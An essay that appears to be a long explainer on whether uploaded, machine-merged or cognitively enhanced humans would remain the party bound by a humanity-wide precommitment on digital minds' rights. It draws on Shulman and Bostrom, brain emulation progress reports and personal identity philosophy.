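# Uploaded and Enhanced Humans and the Identity of the Party to Humanity's Commitments on Digital Minds

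## What would humanity be committing itself to, and who would be bound?

A precommitment is a decision to restrict one's own later choices, made because one expects to have worse judgment later. A gambler makes one when he asks a casino to turn him away next month. Humanity might some day make one about digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware, whatever their origin. It might fix in advance what such minds may own, decide or claim, and make those rules hard for itself to change later.

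Some of the people who later live under that commitment may run on computers, think partly with machinery, or have mental powers well above anyone's today. Are they still the party that made the commitment? And can anyone still apply a rule that treats humans and digital minds as separate groups? Hardly anyone has written on exactly these questions. The nearest work concerns personal identity, promises, constitutions and the moral status of machines, and most of it addresses other problems.

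### Ulysses and the mast

The standard example of precommitment is the story of Odysseus, or Ulysses, and the Sirens in Homer's *Odyssey* (A. T. Murray's translation, 1919). The goddess Circe warns him that no sailor who hears the Sirens' song comes home, so his crew should row past with wax in their ears. If he wants to listen, they should tie him to the mast, and if he begs them to let him go, they should tie him tighter. When he hears the song, he signals for release, and two of the crew add more rope. The crew unties him once the ship is out of earshot.

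In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) says he likes to ask his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, since he first orders them to keep him tied to the mast and later orders them to release him. *Binding the Self* (2023), an article in the journal *Ethics*, proposes that a person's earlier will has authority over her later will only so far as it better expresses the values she still holds at the later time. Before the song began, Ulysses wanted to get home, and presumably he still does while he strains at the ropes. His first order expresses that wish better than his second. But this condition works only because Ulysses is the same man at both times and still has some of the same values.

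In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster divides what people guard against into passion, changes in their preferences, and time-inconsistency (roughly, the tendency to drop a plan when the time comes to carry it out). He says they do this by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or keeping themselves from learning that it exists.

Many writers have thought that a whole society can bind itself in the same way, using a constitution to protect itself against its own predictable folly. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which includes that chapter, traces the analogy back to Spinoza, who pointed to Persian kings with no power to repeal established law. Elster has become less convinced of the idea. In the preface, he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with a blunt correction: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster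 thinks this goes too far, but he finds it more accurate than the idea that people write constitutions mainly to bind themselves. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. The correction matters here because a commitment about digital minds would restrain both its makers and beings who had no part in making it, many of whom would not yet exist.

### Why bind in advance?

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) supplies most of the reasons. It applies principles that most people already accept to minds that can multiply as fast as someone can buy hardware. Suppose the state pays everyone a basic income out of taxes. If digital minds have an equal claim to it, then as they multiply, the payment must eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. If officials instead send the money where it does the most good, it goes to the minds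 that are cheap to run, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day could keep one of them alive for a year. If each mind has a vote, the digital majority controls both the payments and property law. Humans could lose nearly everything through a series of decisions that each looked fair, even if nobody was wicked or confused.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns that powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade. It also warns that a person could accept a change to her own motives without foreseeing its drawbacks, and then be unwilling to reverse it because the new motives protect themselves. This second danger closely resembles the Sirens' song. The paper further argues that if wars and expropriations kept their historical frequency but ran at digital speed, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime,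 so human security requires "ultra-stable" protections. Yet it also advises against making too many specific permanent choices early. Following both pieces of advice is difficult, and a precommitment that tried to do so would have to cover very few things and be very firm about them.

The forum post *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI* uses the image more loosely, applying it to AI development in general rather than to what digital minds may own or claim. Legislators have begun to settle the status of AI early, without describing this as a Ulysses pact. A Missouri bill would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from owning property, managing a company, or being a person or spouse, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). The sponsor of a similar Oklahoma bill said he wanted to "get ahead of the game", according to Public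 Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), which lists Idaho, Utah, Washington and South Carolina among the states with similar laws or proposals. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports another proposal from a Kentucky Democrat.

These bills are weak evidence that anyone wants a precommitment in the strict sense. They are ordinary statutes, which a later legislature can repeal by an ordinary vote, and one reason their sponsors give is to stop companies from shifting blame onto software. They do show a wish to answer the question before it becomes pressing, and how soon definitions cause trouble. A witness for the Missouri Chamber of Commerce told senators that the bill's definitions were unclear, and he was thinking only of businesses that build AI tools. It is much harder to say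 whether a scanned human brain would count as "AI."

The case for binding has a serious weakness, which is that humanity does not know that the claims of digital minds are dangerous in the way Ulysses knew the Sirens' song was. Some of those claims may be just. Shulman and Bostrom themselves ask whether privileging humans would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy, and they recall how often people have defended similar privileges that later generations rejected. If people judge these claims better as they get to know digital minds, an early commitment would lock in the worse judgment. It is also unclear whether denying digital minds rights serves human interests. Salib and Goldstein (2026, *Virginia Law Review*) argue that giving AIs certain private-law rights, including the right to bring tort claims, would let humans and AIs make repeated small transactions that benefit both. The argument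 from distrust is therefore stronger for guaranteeing humans a minimum they could not easily regain once lost than for a general ban on digital minds owning or claiming anything.

### Uploads, merged persons and enhanced persons

These proposals mostly concern new digital minds, which are not copies of a person. An AI system trained from scratch to work as an adviser would be one, if it had interests that matter morally for its own sake.

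An upload is a digital mind made by scanning and emulating a particular person's brain. Nobody can make one yet, but Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* describes a world in which tens of thousands of people have been uploaded. The uploads live in a simple virtual town of offices, flats and parks. They take jobs and fall in love, and some exchange emails with the biological person they came from. Each upload at first thinks just as that person does, but then their lives diverge.

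A merged person does part of her thinking with attached or implanted machinery. To argue that uploads would be conscious, Karnofsky imagines in the same FAQ that surgeons replace one of your neurons with a device that takes in and sends out exactly the same signals, then another, and so on through the whole brain. He argues that you would notice nothing at any point. Halfway through, you are a merged person. Once every neuron has been replaced, an engineer could move the connected devices out of your head and feed them the same signals, and the result would be a digital version of you. Anyone who wants a legal line between human and digital has to draw it somewhere along that series, but no step looks more important than the one before.

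An enhanced person has mental capacities well beyond the present human range, by biological or technical means. For example, a judge might take a gene therapy at forty and by fifty be able to hold an entire body of case law in her head and reason about all of it at once. A rule about hardware would not apply to her, because she still thinks with a biological brain, but she may have less in common with her younger self than a new upload has with the person who was scanned.

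### What the proposals would reserve for humans

Shulman and Bostrom's name for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being is a super-beneficiary. To show how a digital mind could be one they suppose that the energy which keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life for one. They then compare three ways of dividing the world's resources:

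- (A) 100% to humans
- (B) 100% to super-beneficiaries
- (C) 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans

Someone who cares only about total well-being would rank (B) first and consider (C) about 99.99% as good. An ordinary human point of view ranks (A) first, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest that (C) may be more than 90% as desirable, because digital minds would create so much wealth that even a ten-thousandth of it would be enormous. Both sides should then be glad to give up some chance of their favourite outcome for a better chance of (C), as long as they don't yet know who will have the upper hand.

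The 90% figure depends on how quickly people stop caring about extra wealth. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth and today's level counts as zero, cutting the human share by a factor of ten thousand removes four tenfold increases in wealth. (C) then reaches 90% of (A) only if there are forty tenfold increases in total, making total wealth 10<sup>40</sup> times today's. If satisfaction levels off sooner, a far smaller total would be enough. This arithmetic is not in Shulman and Bostrom, and it doesn't affect their main point, since almost any human would prefer (C) to (B) by a wide margin. They think describing such an outcome is easier than finding an arrangement that reliably stops one party from trampling the other afterwards. A precommitment is one candidate for such an arrangement.

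The later *Propositions* are more generous. Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively list three minimum levels for humanity's part in a good outcome, and call the case for each plausible but weaker than the one before. First, everybody should get at least a fantastically good life. Second, everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which comes to 0.0008% for 8 billion people. Third, "incumbent humanity" should control a significant fraction, for example 10%, with a broad distribution.

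Incumbent humanity most naturally means the people who are here when the great change comes, but the group's boundaries are already unclear. Bostrom and Shulman think that past generations should perhaps count as equal beneficiaries, since carrying out the wishes of the dead arguably benefits them. More awkwardly, the fantastically good life in their first minimum includes the option of "posthuman" development. Elsewhere they mention cognitive enhancement and, for people who upload, thinking orders of magnitude faster. *Sharing the World* adds in a footnote that enhanced or uploaded humans could have at least part of what makes digital lives so good.

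So these proposals protect a group while offering its members the chance to become something else. A woman who accepts may become a super-beneficiary, and it is then unclear whether she draws on the 0.01% or the 99.99%. The three allocations can be compared only as long as nobody belongs to both groups.

### Two questions and three roles

One question is whether the later party is the one that made the commitment. Another is whether anyone can still identify the class that the commitment protects. Answering one does not answer the other.

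Suppose philosophers convinced everyone that an upload is the same person who was scanned. That would answer the first question for her, but officials would still have to decide whether she may draw on a fund meant to protect humans from minds that run on computers. Now suppose three centuries pass, nobody uploads, and every living person is a biological human with greatly enhanced powers. Officials could easily list the protected class, but it would be quite unclear whether these people are the party that bound itself.

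The word "human" also covers three roles: the makers, who adopt the commitment; the keepers, who later have the power to keep or revise it; and the beneficiaries, whom it protects. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses makes the commitment, his crew keep it, and everyone aboard benefits. The arrangement works because the crew cannot hear the song. Humanity has no such crew, and its keepers would be the very people whose later judgment the makers distrust. Bostrom and Shulman discuss one possible substitute, the "treaty bot", an AI built to enforce an agreement permanently. They say that for many purposes it would need at least human-level general intelligence, so the keeper might well be a digital mind.

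Today the same population fills all three roles, so the word "human" is enough to cover them. Suppose a voter called Ana helps adopt a settlement, a lasting agreement that divides resources, votes or rights between humans and digital minds. Ten years later she uploads, and her body does not survive the scan. If the upload is Ana, she is one of the makers. Her neighbours may still not want her as a keeper, because the settlement was meant to keep such decisions away from minds that someone could reprogram electronically. She can claim the benefits because the others promised her a share and she never gave it up. They can reply that she now lives on a fraction of what a body costs and no longer needs the protection. Reasonable people could include her in two of the roles but not the third, and disagree about which two, but if the text uses only the word "human", she has to be treated the same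 way in all three.

### A model charter

These problems are easier to examine in a settlement with fixed terms. The model charter below is invented for illustration, and nobody has proposed it. Its 10% figure follows Bostrom and Shulman's example, and its other figures are round numbers.

1. The 8 billion humans alive at the time adopt it.
2. It reserves 10% of all resources for humans, in equal shares.
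3. Only a simple majority of humans can amend it.

On the first day each person's share is one eighty-billionth of everything, and an amendment needs 4,000,000,001 votes. This is fairly loose self-restraint, because the charter would let people give up the share if AIs persuaded that many of them to do so. It works mainly by Elster's second method, making the option harder and slower to take, since no parliament, court or company can sign the share away on its own authority. The charter restrains new digital minds much more tightly. They get no vote on amendments, however many of them there come to be, which is consistent with Seip's view. The charter does not define "human". Drafters today might well leave the word undefined too, because nobody would doubt whom it covered on the day of adoption.

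## How near are uploading, merging with machines and cognitive enhancement?

In October 2026, everyone the charter might cover is still plainly human. Nobody has been uploaded, and no implant or gene therapy has given anyone mental powers outside the ordinary range. Some techniques are much further along than others, but if advanced AI arrives before any of them matures, only unmodified people will be around to write a settlement.

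### Uploading

An upload would require an emulation of one particular brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that behaves as a brain does because it reproduces the brain's internal causes. It calls a model that only matches the brain's outputs a simulation. The report divides the work of emulation into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and running a model built from both.

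Researchers have to record neural activity in a living brain, either by inserting electrodes or by genetically altering neurons so that active cells glow under a microscope. Electrodes detect each spike, the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals, but they reach a few thousand cells at most. Microscopes cover far more cells but usually miss individual spikes. No one has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover roughly half.

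Technicians map a brain after death. They fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The finished wiring diagram is a connectome. Reconstructing each neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced the largest complete map so far, which covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord and contains more than 166,000 neurons.

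The table draws on Zanichelli and colleagues and on Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay by the report's project lead.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | about 140,000 | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Recorded at once | tens of thousands | about 1 million | tiny samples, in clinics |
| Mapped | whole brain | 1 cubic millimetre, about 120,000 neurons | 1 cubic millimetre, 104 neurons fully proofread |
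| Best running model | whole brain, very simple neurons | single regions | all neurons, mostly guessed wiring |

The last entry is less impressive than it looks. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, covering about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

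The main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data, not computing power, according to the State of Brain Emulation Report's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the same project. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to its inputs or changes with experience. Researchers can hope to record nearly everything in small animals, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of large brains to stay sparse for the foreseeable future. Researchers will therefore have to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

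Estimates for a mouse connectome differ enormously. *Scaling up connectomics*, a report from the British research charity Wellcome, treats it as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years and says proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with existing technology. Schons gives Wellcome's costs as $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for proofreading. He says recent advances offer a way to do the whole job in about five years for $100 million, although later in the essay he puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions.

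The $100 million figure is hard to reconcile with his other numbers. It comes to about $1.40 per neuron, but proofreading a single rodent neuron now costs about $1,000. He says that Google's tracing software reduces human proofreading about eightyfold, which would still leave a cost of nearly $900 million. Much of the remaining saving would have to come from a method like that of E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that labels neurons with proteins so that each has its own colour and software can tell them apart. E11 Bio attributes more than 95% of a mouse connectome's cost to proofreading, so the $100 million figure is possible if the labels work across a whole brain, though no one has yet completed a mouse connectome to confirm it.

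Schons thinks that researchers could produce a good emulation of a fly's brain in three to eight years. The Allen Institute, a research organisation that employs one of the report's co-authors, gave the same range in May 2026. Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for emulating a human brain, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

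He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. Such a mind would not be an upload of any particular person, so it could not claim to be someone who had voted for the charter. With a true upload, the original person will die if engineers have to slice the brain to copy it. The upload could not then exchange emails with the person it came from, as Karnofsky's digital people do.

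### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026, Andregg's *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) called a simulation by his San Francisco company, Eon Systems, "a real uploaded animal". He claimed 91% "behavior accuracy" without explaining what the figure measured. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more careful account.

Eon's engineers had combined existing models: one of about 140,000 fly neurons based on a real connectome, one of part of the visual system, and one of a fly's body with 87 joints. In the company's video, the simulated fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends signals for what the body touches or tastes to the matching sensory neurons and updates the brain model. It then reads the activity of a handful of the neurons that carry commands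 from brain to body. Some of these set the speed, some steer, and others start grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs.

Eon admits its engineers chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand. It also says that activity in the visual system hardly affects what the fly does, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

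The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga's view that a random network connected to the body in this way might also produce a walking fly. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a similar point by experiment in a preprint, *The digital sphinx*. They attached a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked even though worms have no legs, so a convincing walk is poor evidence that the right brain is controlling the body.

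The preprint's reviewers thought the warning was sound but the experiment was weak. The group had not tried a random network in place of the worm's, whose wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm because worms wriggle rhythmically. It is also unclear how closely the experiment matches Eon's method. The Transmitter says that Eon connected the pieces using deep reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, while Eon Systems describes controllers trained by imitation and links chosen by hand.

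*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes a simpler objection that holds either way. It argues that a short script making the body groom when dusty, eat when it finds sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter it was fair to say that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

A court deciding whether someone was an upload would face the same difficulty, probably first with AI replicas, which are language models trained on a person's letters, messages or diaries. Zanichelli and colleagues use a diary as an example of a simulation that is not an emulation. A model trained on a diary can write in the diarist's style and express her opinions. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had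 none.

Anyone with enough of a dead voter's writing could make a replica that claimed her share under the charter. The replica might well convince her friends that it was her. Officials would need to know how it was made to reject its claim, and they might not be able to learn that by talking to it.

### Implants and embryos

Brain implants so far are medical devices. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, reported 12 implanted patients in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in January 2026. Most have severe paralysis and use the implant to move a cursor or type by intending to move. Schons says that implants of this kind usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time, or about one in 86 million of the brain's neurons. He adds that they are hard to scale to large parts of the brain because inserting each thread damages tissue. The implant transmits the patient's intentions but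 does none of her thinking, so she has merged with a machine only in a very weak sense.

Cognitive enhancement is at least as far off. Parents who use IVF can have their embryos ranked by a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) predicted that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would yield an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points over the couple's average embryo, with wide uncertainty for any one child.

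The gain is small, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the score explains 5% of the variation in IQ across the population, where the standard deviation is 15 points. Roughly half of that variation occurs among siblings, so the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos will have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.025, or about 2.4 points. The best of five embryos is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 2.8 points. Choosing the best of ten raises the gain to only 3.7 points. A score that explained four times as much variation would double these gains, but the children would still be well within the present human range.

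Editing embryos could in principle go further. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. A few start-ups have since said they want to edit embryos to prevent inherited disease. Intelligence is a much harder target because thousands of genetic variants each contribute a tiny amount, so changing a few would achieve almost nothing.

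Both methods are also slow because the children have to grow up, which better genetics cannot change. A child selected as an embryo today could not vote on a settlement until about 2045. No existing treatment for adults resembles the gene therapy that made the imagined judge so formidable.

### Which comes first?

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares these dates with those for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Expert estimates for human emulation start in the mid-2040s, so AGI would very likely come first. The author used the AI system Claude extensively for the estimates and the writing. The memo relies mainly on the State of Brain Emulation Report for its neuroscience, so its agreement with Schons is not independent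 support.

Highly capable AI could then speed up the work but not skip it. The memo estimates 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons compute and change, partly because neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature. Testing on a mouse would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. Done one after another, these steps would take 7 to 20 months. The memo's summary gives a more cautious estimate, that emulation could come several years after AGI but probably not several months after. Schons doubts that AI would speed up every stage, since much of the work is slow chemistry and depends on skills people learn by practice in the lab. The shortest estimates assume that nearly everything works the first time, so a gap of years seems more likely.

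Early uploads might also be poor copies. Most current models leave out the slow changes through which a brain learns, and the memo treats these changes as the main uncertainty. If engineers got the rules for them slightly wrong, the upload might resemble the original person at first but gradually become different, as someone might after taking a drug for years. Philosophers usually ask whether a perfect copy would be the same person, but the first people to upload may get an imperfect one.

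They would also be expensive to run. The memo's estimate is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour for a mind running at up to about five times human speed, or roughly $175 million to $700 million a year. New digital minds might one day be as cheap to run as Shulman and Bostrom imagined, but the first uploads would cost far more.

If AI does come first, unmodified humans may make a settlement that modified humans inherit. Advanced AI would exist but uploads would not, so the people making the settlement might well leave "human" undefined, as the model charter does. A few years later, some of them could start to upload. AI systems would by then have done much of the science, so one side of the settlement would have helped to create members of the other. The memo does not discuss settlements, but this scenario follows from its timetable.

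A long worldwide moratorium on advanced AI could let brain emulation arrive before AGI, though the memo's author thinks a moratorium unlikely. Much more funding for emulation might also do so. The State of Brain Emulation Report puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, while AI now receives hundreds of billions a year. The memo's author accepts that spending on that scale would bring emulation meaningfully sooner, but does not expect anyone to fund it at that level before AGI.

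Humanity could also reverse the order that matters for the charter by delaying the settlement. If people put it off for several decades after AGI, uploads and enhanced people could help make it. Ana might then upload before voting, provided her neighbours agreed that she still had a vote. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, which is a reason to wait.

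## Is an uploaded person the one who made the commitment?

Suppose Ana voted for the model charter and, ten years later, was uploaded flawlessly. The upload is conscious, remembers everything Ana remembered and wants what she wanted. Is it the same person as Ana, or a different person exactly like her? Two coins from the same mint may be indistinguishable without being the same coin.

The answer depends partly on how she uploads. Five cases cover most of the difficulties:

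- Destructive scan: technicians slice up Ana's brain to scan it, which kills her body, and then start one upload.
- Harmless scan: a machine reads her brain without damaging it. Ana walks home, and an upload wakes up as well.
- Gradual replacement: surgeons replace her neurons a few at a time with devices that do the same job.
- Two copies: the scan destroys her brain, and technicians start two uploads at the same moment.
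- Fusion: engineers connect her brain to an AI system so closely that the two become one mind, with memories and aims from both.

### Psychological continuity and the trouble with copies

According to the most popular kind of theory of personal identity, a later person is you if her memories, beliefs and intentions depend in the right way on the ones you have now. An upload made by a destructive scan meets this condition. Eric Olson points out in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that people who hope to upload are relying on a theory of this kind, whether or not they know it.

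The case of two copies is harder because both pass the test equally well, so both seem to be Ana. But then they must be the same person as each other, and they plainly aren't, since one may be awake in Lisbon while the other sleeps in Osaka. Olson thinks this casts doubt on single uploads too. Technicians do the same thing to Ana's brain whether they start one upload or two, so if the procedure cannot move her into a computer when they start two, it is hard to see how it could when they start one.

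The usual fix is a no-branching clause, which says that you survive only if exactly one later person continues your psychology. Under this clause, a single upload of Ana is Ana, but two uploads are two new people who falsely remember voting for the charter. Olson finds this arbitrary, because starting the second upload has no effect on the first. The clause also implies that Ana would not survive a scan that felt like an MRI and left her body unharmed, if the scan produced an upload. Two people would then continue her psychology, so neither would be Ana, and the woman who went home to Ana's family would be a few minutes old. Olson says that, for all he knows, Martians are copying his brain as he writes, in which case he could cease to exist in mid-sentence and nobody would notice.

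Most people would want to say that the woman with Ana's body is Ana and the upload is not, which relies on the continuity of her body. That conflicts with the earlier claim that a person can survive as a single upload without her body.

A stranger solution is to accept both copies. Some philosophers think a person extends through time, and that two people can share a stretch of it, as two railway lines can share a track before separating. On this view, two people shared Ana's body until the scan and have lived apart since. This removes the contradiction, and Olson considers it the best defence that believers in uploading have. It also means that two people cast Ana's one ballot, and that neither could have known about the other.

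### Are people animals?

Olson thinks these puzzles are symptoms of a simpler problem. People are material things, and they appear to be animals. An animal can replace all its matter bit by bit, as everyone does by eating and breathing, but not all at once. A scan may kill the animal or leave it unharmed, but either way the animal stays where it was. Unlike the animal, the computer running the upload was never an embryo of a few dozen cells.

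On this biological view, the destructive scan kills Ana and the upload is somebody new. After the harmless scan, Ana is the woman who walks home. Officials could apply the view easily, since they would only have to keep track of the body.

Olson also asks what could distinguish a person who has moved into a computer from a replica. He imagines that two societies own copies of a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica to question, so that it can spare Wittgenstein himself. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself, to attract tourists. Both would have to run the same scan in the same way. If Olson is right, an official could learn everything about the procedure and still have no basis for deciding whether Ana or a mere replica of her had applied for her share.

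The biological view also has trouble with a case in which surgeons destroy every part of your body except your brain, which they keep working normally. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber finds it hard to deny that you would still exist. Some defenders of the biological view agree, and answer that the living brain would be the same animal with most of its body gone.

### Persons as repeatable patterns

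Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, thinks each side is right about something different. When the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, philosophers call the word a type and each printed instance a token. Walker proposes that this distinction also applies to persons. Bodily continuity determines whether a later being is the same token as Ana, and psychological continuity determines whether it is the same type.

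The destructive scan then ends the token and preserves the type. After the harmless scan, the woman who walks home is Ana in both type and token, while the upload is Ana only in type. The two copies are both the same type as Ana and neither is the original token, so neither has a better claim than the other to be the real Ana, just as no paperback of *Hamlet* has a better claim than another to be the real play.

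To show that the type matters, Walker supposes that you will have a stroke within twelve hours and lose many memories and much of your intelligence. Aliens offer to make a replica of you without the faulty arteries, but only one of the two bodies can live. Most people he has asked would rather the replica survived. He then supposes that aliens have been secretly vaporising everyone's body each night and replacing it with a perfect replica. Anyone who thinks survival requires the same body must conclude that nobody on Earth is more than a day old. Walker doubts that people who learned of this would stop looking after their children or hand back their driving licences. If survival did require the same body, the charter would also have lost all its makers by the morning after the vote, which few people would believe.

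Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, makes a related claim by comparing uploading to faxing. A fax machine sends information, from which another machine prints a copy, while the original paper stays where it was. Copying is enough to preserve a novel but not a painting, so a person can survive uploading only if minds are like novels. Goldwater takes no position on whether they are, but he argues that on all the standard theories, including those based on memory, a mind is more like a painting. If he is right, believers in psychological continuity cannot simply assume that Ana would survive being uploaded.

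People are unlike novels in that they do things. Olson objects that a pattern, like the number seventeen, cannot think or change, whereas people plainly do both. Walker could answer that the tokens do the thinking, but then the upload is a different token from the one that cast the vote. Whether the upload made the commitment depends on which sense of "Ana" the charter uses, and drafters who had never met an upload would have had no reason to specify one.

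### Parfit and what matters

Many of these cases derive from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, rather than identity. Connectedness consists of direct links of memory, intention and character between a person at two times. With two copies, Parfit would say that neither is Ana but that each has nearly everything she could reasonably want from surviving. Officials who accepted this would ask how much of Ana's psychology the upload has kept, rather than whether it is Ana. Just after a good scan, it would have kept almost all of it.

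*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* uses Parfit's view to argue that believing in uploading conflicts with wanting it as a way of living on. People who believe uploading is possible have to think that identity consists only of psychological or physical patterns. But if they want to upload in order to live on, they have to think identity is something more, because on Parfit's argument their own survival matters in the way they suppose only if it is. So if Ana accepts the theory that makes uploading possible, she has less reason to want it.

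Olson doubts that uploads have what matters. Suppose kidnappers are about to scan him harmlessly and then torture either him or the upload, and they let him choose which. If the upload had everything that mattered to him, he should be indifferent, but he would much rather they tortured the upload. He admits he may be mistaken about his own interests.

This seems to conflict with what people told Walker about the stroke, but both reactions may be reasonable. Olson loses nothing by favouring his own body, while Walker's patient would lose much of her mind by doing the same. Someone could prefer the original but still accept a copy when the original is about to be seriously damaged, which is roughly what Walker's theory predicts.

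### Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement

Karnofsky used the replacement of one neuron after another to argue that uploads would be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the same process to argue that people could survive it. Suppose surgeons replace a hundredth of Ana's brain each month with parts that work in exactly the same way. The argument in Chalmers (2014), *Mind Uploading*, can then be put like this:

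1. Ana after the first month is the same person as Ana before it.
2. In each later month, too, the person after the operation is the same as the person before it.
3. If one person is the same as a second, and the second is the same as a third, then the first is the same as the third.
4. So the person with a wholly artificial brain after a hundred months is Ana.

If a hundredth of a brain seems too much to replace at once, the surgeons can replace one neuron at a time. A critic who still thinks the patient dies has to claim that some single neuron makes the difference between life and death.

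The argument assumes that parts that do the same job support the same conscious life. Weber notes that this assumption is widely accepted but controversial, and that Ana's mental life would probably not continue seamlessly if the biological accounts of mind defended by Ned Block and John Searle are right. If it faded as the surgeons worked, the first few operations might be harmless, but by the hundredth she might have been replaced by a machine that isn't conscious.

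A second weakness is that many small steps can make a large difference. A heap of sand still seems to be a heap after you remove one grain, but if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap. "Same person" may be vague in the same way. There might then be months in the middle of the process when it is neither true nor false that Ana is still there, and officials would have to decide whether she still gets a vote as a maker of the commitment.

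Goldwater objects instead that gradual replacement is not uploading at all, because it doesn't transmit anything. Weber regards this as a dispute about a word. But it matters that gradual replacement leaves Ana with an artificial brain in a living body. Weber points out that even on the standard biological view, she could survive the hundred months of surgery, since the rest of the animal is still alive. On that view, she would be at risk of dying only if engineers later removed the devices from her head and ran them somewhere else, because the animal would stay behind.

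### Wiley and Koene on speed and distance

Many people would accept gradual replacement but refuse a destructive scan. In 2016 Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argued that this makes no sense. In Weber's reconstruction, their argument links the two procedures through a third, in which surgeons replace every neuron in the same instant.

They first compare instant replacement with a destructive scan. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that the engineers use the scan to build a physical brain out of artificial neurons, identical to the one that instant replacement produces. The procedures then differ only in where the new brain is. After a scan it may be light years away, whereas instant replacement puts each new neuron a few thousandths of a millimetre from where the old one was. They think it would be absurd for Ana to survive a move of 93 centimetres but not 94, so they conclude that distance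 cannot matter.

Wiley and Koene then compare instant with gradual replacement. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing the whole brain would take about 1,000 days. Surgeons could keep doubling the speed until the replacement was instant. Wiley and Koene see no speed at which Ana could plausibly stop surviving. They conclude that speed cannot matter either, so a person survives both gradual replacement and a destructive scan or survives neither.

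Weber answers that speed matters for everything else. Your car remains the same car if a mechanic replaces one part each year, but not if the mechanic throws away every part overnight and builds the same model from new ones. Weber explains the difference by what causes an object's later states. An object's old parts keep it going, and a new part becomes an old one by working alongside them for a while.

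Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If someone replaces one part per unit, only three parts are new at any time, and old parts do 97% of the object's work. Replacing five parts per unit reduces that to 85%, and replacing ten reduces it to 70%. Replacing all the parts at once leaves no old parts to do the work, and Weber concludes that the original object is gone. A destructive scan has the same result. He adds that, on what is arguably the standard view of personal identity, a person survives only if the physical system that does her thinking survives. So it is reasonable to expect to survive gradual replacement but not a scan.

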